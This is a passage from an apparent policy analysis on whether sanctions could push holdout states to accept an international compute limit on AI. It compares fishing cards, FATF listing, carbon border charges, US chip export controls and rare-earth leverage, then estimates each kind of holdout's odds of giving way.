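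By the end of 2024 the Commission had issued yellow cards to about 28 states and territories, mostly small ones. About eight of these later received red cards, including Cambodia, Guinea, Sri Lanka and Cameroon. About 17 of the 28 had their cards lifted at least once, three of them after a red card. The Philippines' yellow card was lifted after 10 months, South Korea's after 17 and Thailand's after 45. Vietnam received its yellow card in October 2017 and still had it eight years later.

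Reform followed a warning in more than half of the cases, well above the usual one-third success rate for sanctions, and in most of those cases the EU never had to stop a shipment. The figure overstates the policy's success, because the Commission chooses whom to warn and has never carded China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. The Commission also decides when a government has done enough, so a warning lifted for diplomatic convenience can count as a success. Reforms do not always last. Panama and Ghana each got a second yellow card after the first had been lifted, and Thailand's lower house voted in December 2024 to loosen parts of the fishing law that had satisfied the Commission.

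Complying was burdensome but manageable for Thailand, which had to rewrite its law, register and track its vessels, and inspect crews in port. Its seafood industry could have sold more to other markets, but Europe's prices and the damage to the industry's reputation elsewhere made that unattractive.

### Banks as enforcers

In the cases so far, governments stop the trade themselves, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies mostly on private banks. FATF is a body of about 40 governments and organisations that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes lists of countries whose laws or supervision fall short of those standards. It does not call for sanctions on "grey list" countries, which have promised to fix the problems. It asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the handful of countries on the "black list".

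Banks react to the lists anyway. A bank that handles money from a listed country has to check its customers more closely and risks a fine if it misses something. Some banks charge more or delay payments, and others close the accounts local banks use for transfers abroad. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its national income on average.

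The political scientist Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), tested whether FATF's listing changes policy. She studied how long governments took to make terrorist financing a crime in the form FATF requires, before and after it began its current listing process in 2010. Listed countries did so sooner than unlisted ones. Morse attributes the difference to market pressure, since international banks moved resources away from listed states.

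FATF's own totals are consistent with that result. By 2025 it had publicly named 114 countries and territories and removed 86 of them after reforms. Iceland got off the grey list in a year, the United Arab Emirates in about two and Pakistan in a little over four. As with the fishing cards, the body that publishes the list also decides when a country has done enough to be removed. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing one, and few governments want to defend terrorist financing. Some of the listed countries would have passed such laws eventually, though Morse's comparison of speed partly allows for that.

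The black list has failed most clearly with Iran and North Korea, the two countries that have been on it longest. Both were already under heavy financial sanctions, so banks had little business left to withdraw. Listing works on countries that depend on foreign banks and don't strongly object to the rule.

A compute limit could use private companies in the same way. Cloud providers, chip distributors, insurers and banks could treat a listed state's data centres as high-risk customers before any government ordered an embargo. Their caution would put pressure on a state as soon as it was listed, but it would add none if the state had already lost access to these companies.

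### The European carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the carbon dioxide released in making these goods. The importer subtracts any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so a foreign government can collect the money itself by pricing carbon. The ozone treaty's exemption for outsiders that comply follows the same logic.

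There is little evidence of how the EU's carbon border charge has influenced other countries, because the charge is so new. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported from January 2026, and under rules the EU adopted in October 2025, importers start buying certificates for them in February 2027. Any changes other countries have made in response so far came before anyone had paid the charge.

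Some governments have moved in the expected direction. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had planned that expansion for years and has its own climate targets. Turkey is the more persuasive case because the goods covered by the European charge matter more to its economy, and its officials have openly linked the new market to that charge.

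Large targets have mostly fought back. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, India has repeatedly threatened to retaliate, and the United States got the EU to promise in August 2025 to look for more flexibility for American companies. Barrett warned in 2008 that blunt trade restrictions could lack legitimacy and set off a trade war. In economic models where outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, retaliation makes membership in a small coalition less attractive, and trade penalties hold the members together only above a certain coalition size. This is a serious concern for the middle-powers plan, whose first members would account for only a fifth of the world's economy.

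Measurement is a problem too. Barrett notes that two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending for instance on the source of the electricity used to make them. A steelmaker can also send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which cuts the charge without cutting emissions. An AI company in a holdout state could similarly export services from a small, compliant model while training a much larger one for use at home.

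### When the outsider applies the pressure

The United States refused to join the International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, and feared that the court might prosecute American soldiers and officials. It asked other governments to sign bilateral agreements never to hand Americans over to the court. A 2002 law cut off military aid to court members that would not sign, except NATO members and some other allies. According to Morgan and colleagues, this campaign accounts for 71 (38%) of the 186 sanctions cases unrelated to trade that began between 2000 and 2005.

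About a hundred governments signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and more than fifty publicly refused. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed. Colombia, which received far more American military aid than most, signed that September. Brazil and South Africa refused and lost the small amount of aid they had been getting.

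In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley asked what separated the states that signed from those that refused. Dependence on the United States mattered less than one might expect. Governments that valued the court tended to refuse, and so did members with a strong tradition of the rule of law at home, which saw signing as a breach of a promise they had already made. Some were penalised for refusing. This is unusually good evidence that a commitment can hold up against economic pressure, because the demand was almost identical for every state and those that refused had little material reason to do so.

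Many of the hundred signed agreements were also never ratified. Romania signed early, then shelved its agreement after the EU objected. No state left the court because of the campaign. The American military complained that the aid cuts were reducing its influence in Latin America and Africa, and Congress had dropped the main restrictions by early 2008.

If the United States or China stayed out of a compute treaty, it could run the same kind of campaign, threatening to withdraw aid, chips or military protection from members that refused to exempt its companies from inspection. Kelley's result suggests that governments that joined out of conviction would resist this pressure better than those that joined for the benefits. Most of the inducements in the AI proposals are aimed at governments that would join for the benefits.

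### What a compute limit shares with these cases

The five main cases differ in who faced the penalty, what obeying cost and where else the target could turn.

| Penalty | Typical target | Cost of obeying | Alternative for the target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol trade ban | States that used few CFCs; South Korea | Low or delayed; aid for poorer states | Few once the main producers had joined | 163 members after eight years |
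| EU fishing cards | Small and medium-sized fishing states | New laws, inspectors and vessel tracking | Other fish markets, at lower prices | About 17 of 28 cleared |
| FATF lists | Mostly small and middle-income states | New laws and bank supervision | Almost none for international payments | 86 of 114 removed after reforms |
| EU carbon charge | Exporters of steel, cement and similar goods | A carbon price on heavy industry | Other markets; sending only clean goods to the EU | Some new carbon markets; complaints and threats from large states |
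| US pressure over the criminal court | Aid recipients that had joined the court | A promise that broke another promise | Other donors; doing without the aid | About 100 signed, over 50 refused |

The response rates are not strictly comparable, because the Commission and FATF assess their own results and the ozone treaty also offered money. But in every row, most of the targets that gave way were small or sold a great deal to the states applying the pressure, and few gave up anything central to their economy or security.

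A compute limit has one of the ozone treaty's main advantages, because an outsider would need something that only a few suppliers make. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) repeat the standard argument that computing power is a physical resource that can be detected, counted and withheld. A chip embargo would be a credible threat for much the same reason as the CFC ban, but it would reduce chipmakers' sales, whereas the CFC ban protected chemical companies in member states.

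Import bans on AI services look weaker by the same comparison. Customs officers can find the CFCs in a refrigerator, but electronics cleaned with CFCs show no trace of them, so members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning those electronics. Software, engineering designs or drugs developed with the help of an illegally trained model would be like the electronics. Members of an AI treaty could refuse direct access to such a model, but they could hardly trace everything made with it.

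How much a state gives up by complying depends on where the cap is set. The lowest training thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At 10^25, only a few states have companies that would lose anything, although most of these proposals require oversight above the threshold rather than a ban. A threshold of 10^21 would affect ordinary companies and universities in dozens of countries, giving many more governments a reason to stay out.

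Under the ozone treaty, members can also speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list without ratifying the change, which binds all of them after six months. Adding a new chemical does need ratification, and members treat a state that does not ratify as an outsider for that chemical only. A compute treaty could use the quicker procedure to lower its cap as algorithms improve. Governments might hesitate to join, since they would be agreeing to limits they had not seen.

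Two features that made the ozone treaty easy to join would be hard to copy in a treaty capping AI compute. Poorer countries could go on increasing their use of CFCs for years, but a ten-year delay for a frontier AI developer would defeat the purpose of the cap. Companies that had to stop selling CFCs could sell the replacements, while an AI company that had to stop training larger models would have nothing equivalent to sell.

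None of these penalties has made a great power give up something it valued. The EU has not tested its fishing rules on China, and Russia, India and the United States have all resisted its carbon charge. South Korea gave in three times, over the French reprocessing plant in 1976, CFCs in 1992 and illegal fishing between 2013 and 2015. It is also an ally with large data centres, which a coalition might have to persuade. But each time it kept the industry that mattered most to its exports, and it joined the CFC treaty largely to protect that industry. Chips and AI are now among its most important industries, so the same concern for exports could lead it to join a compute treaty or stay out, depending on whether its companies would lose more from the treaty's embargo on outsiders or from its cap on compute.

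## Chip export controls and counter-pressure since 2022

None of the penalties described so far concerned AI. The closest case is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. No other government has used trade restrictions on this scale to affect who can train frontier models, and after four years some of the effects are measurable. The United States has also pressed friendly governments to go along with the controls, and China has pressed the United States to back down. Anyone designing a compute treaty would have to expect both kinds of pressure.

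### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced the controls on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to send China the chips then best suited to training AI, or much of the equipment for making such chips. Nvidia soon sold versions in China that fell just under the limits, and the rules have changed many times since.

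| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that catch Nvidia's adapted chips; licences for Chinese companies' units in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licensing for the whole world, in tiers | Little change, since the Trump administration declined to enforce it |
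| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries | Tighter |

The October 2023 change required a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company wanted to use them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. By May 2026 there was enough doubt about this rule that the bureau issued guidance restating it. Quartz (2026) linked the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end processors through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

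The United States loosened its controls just as sharply, going from blocking the H20 to considering sales of the H200 within nine months. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful by the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of processing power. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions for these sales. An exporter has to show that American buyers will not wait longer for their chips, ship no more than half as much to China as to American customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the goods. Chinese companies' units abroad still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company might get H200s for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Kuala Lumpur.

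The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mainly addresses renting, through which a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in a data centre abroad without the chips entering China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences unless the buyer is American. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on.

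"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing power. An Nvidia H100 counts for 15,824 units, so a data centre can rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s before this rule applies. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, 760 H100s would reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and 10^26 FLOP in four years. The threshold suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it would be much too loose for a coalition trying to enforce that cap.

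### How much computing power the controls have denied China

The best available figure for China's share of frontier AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses its 2025 data, in which China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million chips, or 5.5%. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and a few other restricted markets usually brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the market, it would have about four million chips. It has a little over a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because American companies would have expanded enormously in any case and China's share would probably have fallen even without controls.

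The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power, and Chinese developers have said so. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

The export controls have not come close to preventing China from doing a large training run. If each of the 1.12 million chips matched an H100, 1% of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day and 10^26 in three and a half months. Once a country has this many chips, an embargo can slow further accumulation but can't enforce a compute cap.

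China obtained chips both legally and through smugglers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Worldwide, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner in Epoch's data.

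American officials and companies now argue less about whether smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Johnson describes reports that one firm, Megaspeed, arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If even a small part of a purchase that size can be diverted, a treaty body that counted only licensed sales would miss many chips.

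Chinese factories make up part of the shortfall. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Even then, a year's production would equal about 3% of the world's 2025 stock, and each chip would be weaker than Nvidia's best. Equipment controls seem to have limited production, since Chinese chipmakers can't buy the lithography machines that only ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten also note that only three companies, none of them Chinese, produce high-bandwidth memory for frontier chips.

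The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and at the end of 2026 the best public Chinese models were still some months behind. The true gap may be wider if American companies have not released their strongest models. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can see the lag unusually easily.

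The seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones has two possible explanations. One is that a follower needs fewer resources than a leader because it can copy published methods and learn from the leader's models, so a country with a quarter of the chips may stay only months behind. American officials say Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusation as groundless and says American companies distil Chinese models too. The other explanation is that the controls have not yet had their full effect, because chips bought before each tightening stay in use for years. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so the lag alone doesn't show whether they have worked.

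### No demand that China could meet

The United States never asked China to change its AI policy in return for chips, so the fact that China has not done so is not evidence that sanctions fail.

The bureau cited China's military modernisation and its treatment of minorities as reasons for the 2022 rules, but it did not name anything China could do to have them lifted. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the underlying aim in a speech, arguing that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. China could satisfy that aim only by agreeing to stay behind.

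Later rules also aim at denial. The preamble to the January 2026 rule justifies H200 sales by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and the rule's conditions apply to exporters and their customers. The November 2026 rule is meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models. The controls would therefore probably fall outside the HSE dataset.

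The US government agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025 as part of a trade deal in which China conceded nothing on AI, so the relaxations don't make the controls a test of coercion. If anything, China was applying the pressure at the time.

Still, the four years give some evidence of what an offer to lift the controls would be worth if a coalition made one. In the summer of 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 almost as soon as they could get it, and in September the internet regulator told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November 2026 Bessent described the same reluctance to order. China here resembles the adapted target in Morgan and Kobayashi's argument, which gains little from relief once it has found substitutes. But judging by the smuggling, Chinese companies still want American chips badly, while their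 government seems willing to accept shortages for the sake of a domestic industry.

Washington's record would also make the offer less valuable. The United States reversed its rules on the H20 twice in four months, so Chinese officials would have little reason to expect access to chips to last.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came to align

The American controls on chipmaking equipment would have failed without the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, because Chinese factories could have replaced American machines with ones from the Dutch company ASML or Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron.

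In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send China one of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. American officials lobbied against the sale at the highest level, and in 2019 the Dutch yielded and let the licence lapse. After the United States issued its October 2022 rules, talks in Washington produced an agreement in January 2023 that the Netherlands and Japan would also restrict exports of some of their equipment. None of the three governments published the terms. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the next most advanced lithography machines took effect in September. Both governments cited national security and avoided naming China.

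Washington had strong leverage and hardly needed to mention it. American export law covers foreign machines that contain American parts or rely on American technology, including ASML's, whose light sources are made in San Diego. In October 2023 the United States used this law to restrict two older ASML models unilaterally. When it expanded the equipment controls in December 2024, it exempted countries with equivalent rules, including Japan and the Netherlands. A government that matched the American rules could keep the right to license its own exports. The Dutch had already reclaimed that right for the two older models in September 2024.

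This supports the view that friends give way more readily than adversaries, and sanctions datasets tend to miss quiet cases like it. But both countries gave up little. They went on selling China large amounts of less advanced equipment, and neither gave up a technology it used itself. Under a compute limit, an ally would be asked to stop its own companies from training models, which is a much larger sacrifice.

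The delay also weakened the controls, because Chinese factories used the eleven months between the American rules and the Dutch ones to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. This fits Afesorgbor's finding that firms stockpile when they expect sanctions.

Aligning with US export controls also exposed the Netherlands to pressure from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports of the cheap, simple chips that Nexperia packages there. Carmakers across Europe warned that they would have to stop production within weeks, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order, less than two months after it was issued. A coalition of middle powers that confronted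 a superpower over AI should expect similar retaliation against whichever member is easiest to hurt.

### One country in two coalitions

Since late 2025 the United States has been trying to build its bilateral arrangements into a wider group through Pax Silica, a non-binding State Department initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models and to coordinate export controls. China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. Kazakhstan is the only country in both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counts 25 signatories of Pax Silica and 29 founding signatories of the Chinese organisation.

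Michael Martina of Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI in June, some of them outside Pax Silica (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft says "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warns that governments cannot combine membership of Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. It does not name China. A US official told Reuters that countries that joined both would be excluded from the American coalition.

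So far the threat has gone no further. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, a 9 November opinion piece in the Astana Times, reported that the State Department had not sent the letter and might still change its wording. Kazakhstan had not commented publicly and was working with both sides. On 6 November its president and the King of Jordan hosted an international security meeting on AI in Central Asia.

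The Chinese organisation has kept growing and had 38 members by 19 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. We can infer little about the threat from this growth, since the new members may have decided to join before the draft leaked and many were probably never candidates for Pax Silica. The 24 Pax Silica countries that have stayed out of the Chinese body are of more interest. Some may have foreseen American displeasure and others may never have wanted to join, but, as with other standing threats, we can't tell from the count how many were deterred.

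Kazakhstan is a small state that depends heavily on one supplier but still refuses to choose sides. Both of its national supercomputers run on H200s, and according to RUSI, the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. It also plans a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia processors. The draft letter threatens only Kazakhstan's membership in Pax Silica, which brings access to joint investments, and not its supply of chips. A threat to stop licensing chips would be far more serious, but both governments know that carrying it out would also harm American interests, because the United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals and welcomed it into Pax Silica for that reason.

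A compute treaty would put a state in Kazakhstan's position if the United States or China led it alone, but not if they led it together. A state that refused to join a treaty led by one could turn to the other's bloc. That bloc's chips may be worse and scarcer, but models are easy to replace. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicted in June that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models at the margin.

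### Rare earths and what Washington gave up

China has shown that a government can force concessions from the United States by withholding a critical good, in this case rare earths. These metals are used in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft, weapons and electronics. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It then issued few licences. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. Under a deal reached in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted restrictions it had imposed in May on chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts. In July the United States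 also agreed to license the H20, and Lutnick told CNBC that this was part of the arrangement over magnets.

A second, larger round began on 29 September, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States cut a 20% tariff to 10% and suspended its ownership rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year. The licensing system China introduced in April stayed in place.

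Pape would call this a trade war, and each side gave something up. But the United States withdrew a national security rule a few weeks after issuing it because a rival threatened American manufacturers, whereas Biden's officials had always treated export controls as separate from trade bargaining. In both rounds the pressure worked within three months, faster than most successes in the HSE dataset.

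China's gains were limited, though. It won the removal of measures that were weeks or months old and the return of a chip that American companies were eager to sell. The United States kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips and its controls on equipment, which matter much more to China. The later decision to sell the H200 is hard to attribute to Chinese pressure, since Nvidia had lobbied for it and Beijing did not seem especially keen. In July 2026, China warned that it would take "all necessary measures" against American sanctions on its AI companies, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The Commerce Department still tightened the chip rules again a year after the truce.

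A coalition of middle powers could control goods as critical as rare earths if it included the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines, Taiwan, which fabricates the processors, and South Korea, which makes most of the memory. Together they could stop American companies from getting new chips, which would deny them computing power directly as well as hurt the American economy. But China made its decision alone, had an economy large enough to absorb retaliation, and did not depend on the United States for its defence. Taiwan and South Korea do depend on it for theirs, and ASML can't build its machines without American parts. China also asked the United States to give up only a recent, minor rule about subsidiaries, while the coalition would be asking it to give up frontier AI, which it appears to value far more.

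China's use of its mineral leverage also weakened it, because customers now know that China may restrict supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the only American company with a working rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Pax Silica is also partly meant to find minerals outside China. Building mines and refineries takes years, so China will keep much of its advantage for some time.

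### How long chips will provide leverage

The same process is under way with chips, which the United States and its allies supply. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they came to want to. It gives no timetable because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

Some of the leverage should last because new chips come from a handful of factories, and Barnett judges them much easier to track than chips already sold. New manufacturing processes have also historically taken decades to mature. But the number of chips outside the United States is growing quickly, and Barnett rates both kinds of loss as difficult to reverse. If Kazakhstan completes its complex, it will have enough processors to reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, even if they are no faster than H100s. Within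 a few years, a state that an embargo could have stopped outright can already have the chips it needs.

Better algorithms may weaken export controls more than the spread of hardware does. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and considers this almost impossible to reverse. The next table shows how long a state with a thousand H100s would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using both ends of that range and a middle value.

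| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Starting now | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 13 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 60 times | 3.2 years | 19 days | 8 hours |

At the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, an embargo that holds a small state to a thousand chips delays it by about two years, because the state would finish soonest by waiting a year before it started training. At the fastest rate, the delay is about one year. The estimates come from different methods and periods, and a treaty might slow progress by restricting research, as MIRI's draft would. But the estimated yearly rates differ twentyfold, so a coalition couldn't know in advance how long its main penalty would work.

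A chip embargo would give no leverage over a dangerous model that someone had already trained. Barnett notes that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. To stop a holdout from running such a model, an embargo would have to deny it even a few processors, which no embargo has come close to doing.

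Barnett recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment, and offering small buyers cloud access so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. The American record supports the equipment controls, which have held back Chinese factories more clearly than the chip controls have held back Chinese AI models. It gives less support to the rest of the proposal, because refusing to sell chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, whose factories no foreign supplier controls. China was already subsidising its chip industry by 2014, so the controls did not create its ambition to build one, but they have given the industry customers it might otherwise have struggled to win.

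The November 2026 rule also conflicts with the advice on cloud access. A Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia uses chips that an inspector could visit and the operator could switch off, unlike a company that buys smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Closing the rental market makes sense for a government trying to hold back a rival, but a coalition that hoped to bring that rival into a compute limit might prefer to leave the market open and require inspection as a condition of access.

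## Estimating the odds for four kinds of holdout

A coalition can estimate how likely a holdout is to give way by starting from the record of similar demands and adjusting for how its case differs. Giving way here means that the government accepts the compute limit and largely keeps to it because of economic pressure, without anyone using force. No government has faced sanctions over such a limit, so the adjustments rest heavily on judgement.

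### The starting rates

For an ally with large data centres, a rival frontier power or a superpower, the closest large comparison group is the HSE category of major policy change, where 10 of 33 sanctions (30%) succeeded. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 17% to 47%. That interval accounts only for chance, not for disputes over which cases count as successes, and Pape's recount suggests those disputes could lower the rate much further.

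The rate may also have risen over time. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extended the count to 2014 and split it at 1970. Demands for major policy change succeeded in 2 of 16 cases before then and 8 of 20 since. If the true rate had never changed, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the improvement may not be real.

The demand could equally be classed as military impairment. Without covert or military action, sanctions with that goal worked in 2 of 15 observations, or 13%. Miller's figure for nuclear programmes already under way is almost the same, at 3 of 22. The low estimates for these three holdouts therefore start from 13% and the high estimates from 47%.

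A small state with few chips would be asked to sign and admit inspectors, a more modest demand. Sanctions with modest demands succeeded in 22 of 43 cases, or 51%, with an interval from 37% to 65%.

### The adjustments

The HSE regressions estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of success, so the adjustments here also multiply the odds. For the small state, 22 successes to 21 failures gives odds of 1.05. Multiplying by 0.7 for cost, 1.5 for the coalition and 1.5 for the lack of substitutes gives odds of 1.65, or a 62% chance of success.

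| Holdout | Starting rate | Relations | Cost | Coalition | Substitutes | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with few chips | 51% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 42–75% |
| Ally with large data centres | 30% | 1.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 42% | 21–60% |
| Rival frontier power | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 4–18% |
| Superpower facing smaller states | 30% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% | 2–23% |

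Each range shows how much the estimate changes if the starting rate is at its low or high end, or if the coalition and substitutes columns are left out.

The small state might be friendly or hostile to the coalition, so the estimate includes no adjustment for relations. In the HSE data, sanctions over modest goals cost the target about 1.9% of national product on average, while a chip embargo would cost a country with few chips almost nothing. The regression multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each percentage point of cost, so the cost adjustment lowers them to about 0.7 of their starting value. The coalition adjustment of 1.5 is roughly midway between the TIES result, where the odds of success were 2.3 times as high for several senders as for one, and the HSE data, which show no such gap. The adjustment for substitutes is a guess that assumes the United States and China are both in the coalition,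 which would leave the state almost nowhere to buy chips. If only one of them led it, the coalition and substitutes adjustments would both be hard to defend, and the estimate would fall to 42%.

The ally faces the harder demand, but its friendly relations with the coalition raise the odds of success. Relations in the 33 major-policy cases were close to neutral on average, so an ally is about one step friendlier, and the regression multiplies the odds by 1.6 for each step. That multiplier is the most doubtful number taken from data, because the TIES data show no consistent effect of alliances. The cost adjustment of 1 holds only if the coalition threatens tariffs or financial restrictions as well as a chip embargo. Those would be needed to match the average loss in major-policy cases, which Hufbauer and colleagues put at about 2.2% of national product (5.5% in successes and 0.7% in failures).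 With a chip embargo alone, the estimate drops to about a third. The 0.7 for substitutes is a guess at how much an existing stock of chips would help the ally wait. The low end of the ally's range is probably too low, since the only two successes behind the 13% rate were South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies.

Relations lower the odds for the rival frontier power by about as much as they raise them for the ally. The cost figure assumes that sanctions would hurt such a large economy by one percentage point less than average. The 0.5 for substitutes assumes that a domestic chip industry would help the target about as much as a black knight would. In the HSE regressions, a black knight's help cut the odds by more than half, though the effect was not statistically significant.

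At least 11 of the 15 attempts to impair a state's military without force were against neutral or hostile states, and another seven demands for major policy change were against adversaries. None of these 18 succeeded. If the true chance of success were the estimated 9%, that would happen about one time in six, so 9% is possible but may be too high. Hufbauer notes that the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have all resisted Western sanctions, as Japan did before the Second World War.

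Almost everything in the superpower's row is judgement. Friendly relations help a sender mainly when the target depends on the sender, and the United States doesn't depend on Canada or Japan in that way, so the adjustment for relations is 1. The coalition adjustment of 0.4 reflects how easily a superpower could split its opponents. The 0.5 for substitutes assumes that at least one major chip supplier stays out. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all took part, that adjustment could rise to 1 and the estimate to 11%. Leaving out both the coalition and substitutes adjustments raises the estimate to 23%, above the 17% that the same change gives for the rival. The superpower's low estimate therefore depends on the assumption that smaller states would struggle to hold together. We can't test this with the HSE data, because in most of its cases the sender's economy was far larger than the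 target's.

### When several states must give way

One determined state can make a compute limit fail, so the chance that every holdout gives way matters more than the average chance that any one does. If five holdouts each have an independent 50% chance of giving way, the chance that all five do is about 3%. For an even chance that all five give way, the coalition would need an 87% chance with each.

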